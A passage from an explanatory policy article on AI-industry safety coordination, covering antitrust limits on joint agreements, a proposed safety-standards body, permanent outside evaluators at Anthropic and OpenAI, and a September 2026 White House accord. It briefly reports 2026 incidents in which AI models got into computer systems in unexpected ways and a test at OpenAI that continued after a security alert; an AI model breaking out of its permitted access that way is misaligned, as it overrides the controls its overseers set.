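| Exchange plans for training and release dates | High | Companies can match each other's timing without an open agreement |
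| Refuse to do business with developers that fail a joint test | Medium to high | This can shut out a competitor |
| Adopt a common test but decide separately when to release | Low to medium | The risk depends on who writes the test and who can take it |
| Share flaws, attacks or test methods | Low | Each company still competes on products, prices and timing |

Amodei has asked for an exemption from antitrust law, while OpenAI thinks companies don't need one. Each could be right about a different kind of agreement. Companies already share jailbreaks through the Forum without an exemption, and in 2014 the US antitrust authorities said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. A joint decision to stop training for six months is much closer to what the law forbids, so companies that made one without an exemption would be taking a serious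 legal risk.

Congress could limit an antitrust exemption to particular safety agreements, give it an end date and require officials to supervise the discussions. The US government set a precedent during the pandemic, when it used the Defense Production Act to give companies that coordinated medical supplies a defence against antitrust claims. But a US exemption wouldn't protect companies from the EU's competition rules.

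Companies can also ask Congress for a law that slows all developers down. American antitrust law generally allows competitors to lobby together, even for rules that would restrict competition. A law would bind developers that refuse to join a voluntary agreement, but it could take a long time to pass, as the stalled federal bills show.

### The worry about smaller rivals

Some people in the industry fear that SAFA would make it harder for new developers to compete, especially those that publish open-weight models. Large companies could write standards that suit their own products and that only they can afford to meet. For example, a $2 million audit would hardly affect a company with billions in revenue but might use up much of a start-up's budget.

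Large companies have misused standards bodies before. In the 1980s, American makers of steel conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against plastic conduit. The association rejected it, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law applied to this tactic.

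SAFA could reduce the danger by publishing its tests, giving smaller developers a vote, and exempting models that aren't capable enough to be dangerous. It couldn't exempt every small developer, though, because a small company can also build a dangerous model. Basing audit fees on revenue would better address the cost.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic pledged, without waiting for other companies, to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to its systems, which is one part of Amodei's plan. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, as ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Each company can do this separately, so the pledges raise little antitrust risk.

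Outside evaluators often get a model for a short time just before release, when the developer is keen to launch. Permanent access could let them watch a model throughout its development and see results that the company hadn't planned to share. At OpenAI, evaluators with such access might have seen the security alert of 27 June and objected when staff allowed the test to continue.

Access wouldn't give the evaluators power to stop a test. They would also need to be free to warn the government or the public, and confidentiality agreements could prevent this. Evaluators who work alongside a company's staff every day may also lose their independence and start to see problems as the company does. American bank regulators have long kept examiners inside the largest banks, and a 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that its examiners were too deferential to the banks. Rotating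 evaluators regularly would help, as would paying them from a common fund so that they didn't depend on the company they were checking.

In July 2026, before these pledges, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that companies' safety frameworks sometimes lacked genuinely independent audits or didn't make clear who had the authority to decide. It credited Anthropic with committing to third-party audits.

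### The White House accord

In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that also includes outside auditors. The companies met administration officials on 3 December and set deadlines, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company agreed to introduce controls that stop its models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as happened in the 2026 incidents.

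| Commitment | Announced | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety information through the Forum | March 2025 | In use among six companies |
| Launching SAFA | September 2026 | Planned for the end of 2026 or early 2027 |
| Giving outside evaluators permanent access at Anthropic and OpenAI | September 2026 | Pledged; start not established |
| Accord: internal safety team, external auditor and a process for introducing controls | September 2026 | Due by 31 December 2026 |
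| Accord: minimum standards for internal controls, and a review by an independent board committee | September 2026 | Due by 31 January 2027 |

The accord fits Zuckerberg's view better than SAFA does, because each company sets up its own controls and hires its own auditor. That may explain why Meta could sign it. The accord also avoids most of the antitrust problem, since the companies aren't agreeing on when to release their models. But no one has accredited any auditors for this work. SAFA was supposed to accredit them, and it probably won't be ready before the companies have to choose their auditors.

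The accord has no legal penalties, but its deadlines make it easier to check than a statement of principles. The day after the White House meeting, King Charles III launched one such statement, the Dumfries House Principles, at Buckingham Palace. According to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), executives from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies attended. Under the principles, developers and the organisations that use their models share responsibility for foreseeable harm, but the principles aren't meant to shape future regulation. In January, by contrast, anyone will be able to ask the accord's six signatories who their auditor is and what it has been allowed to examine.
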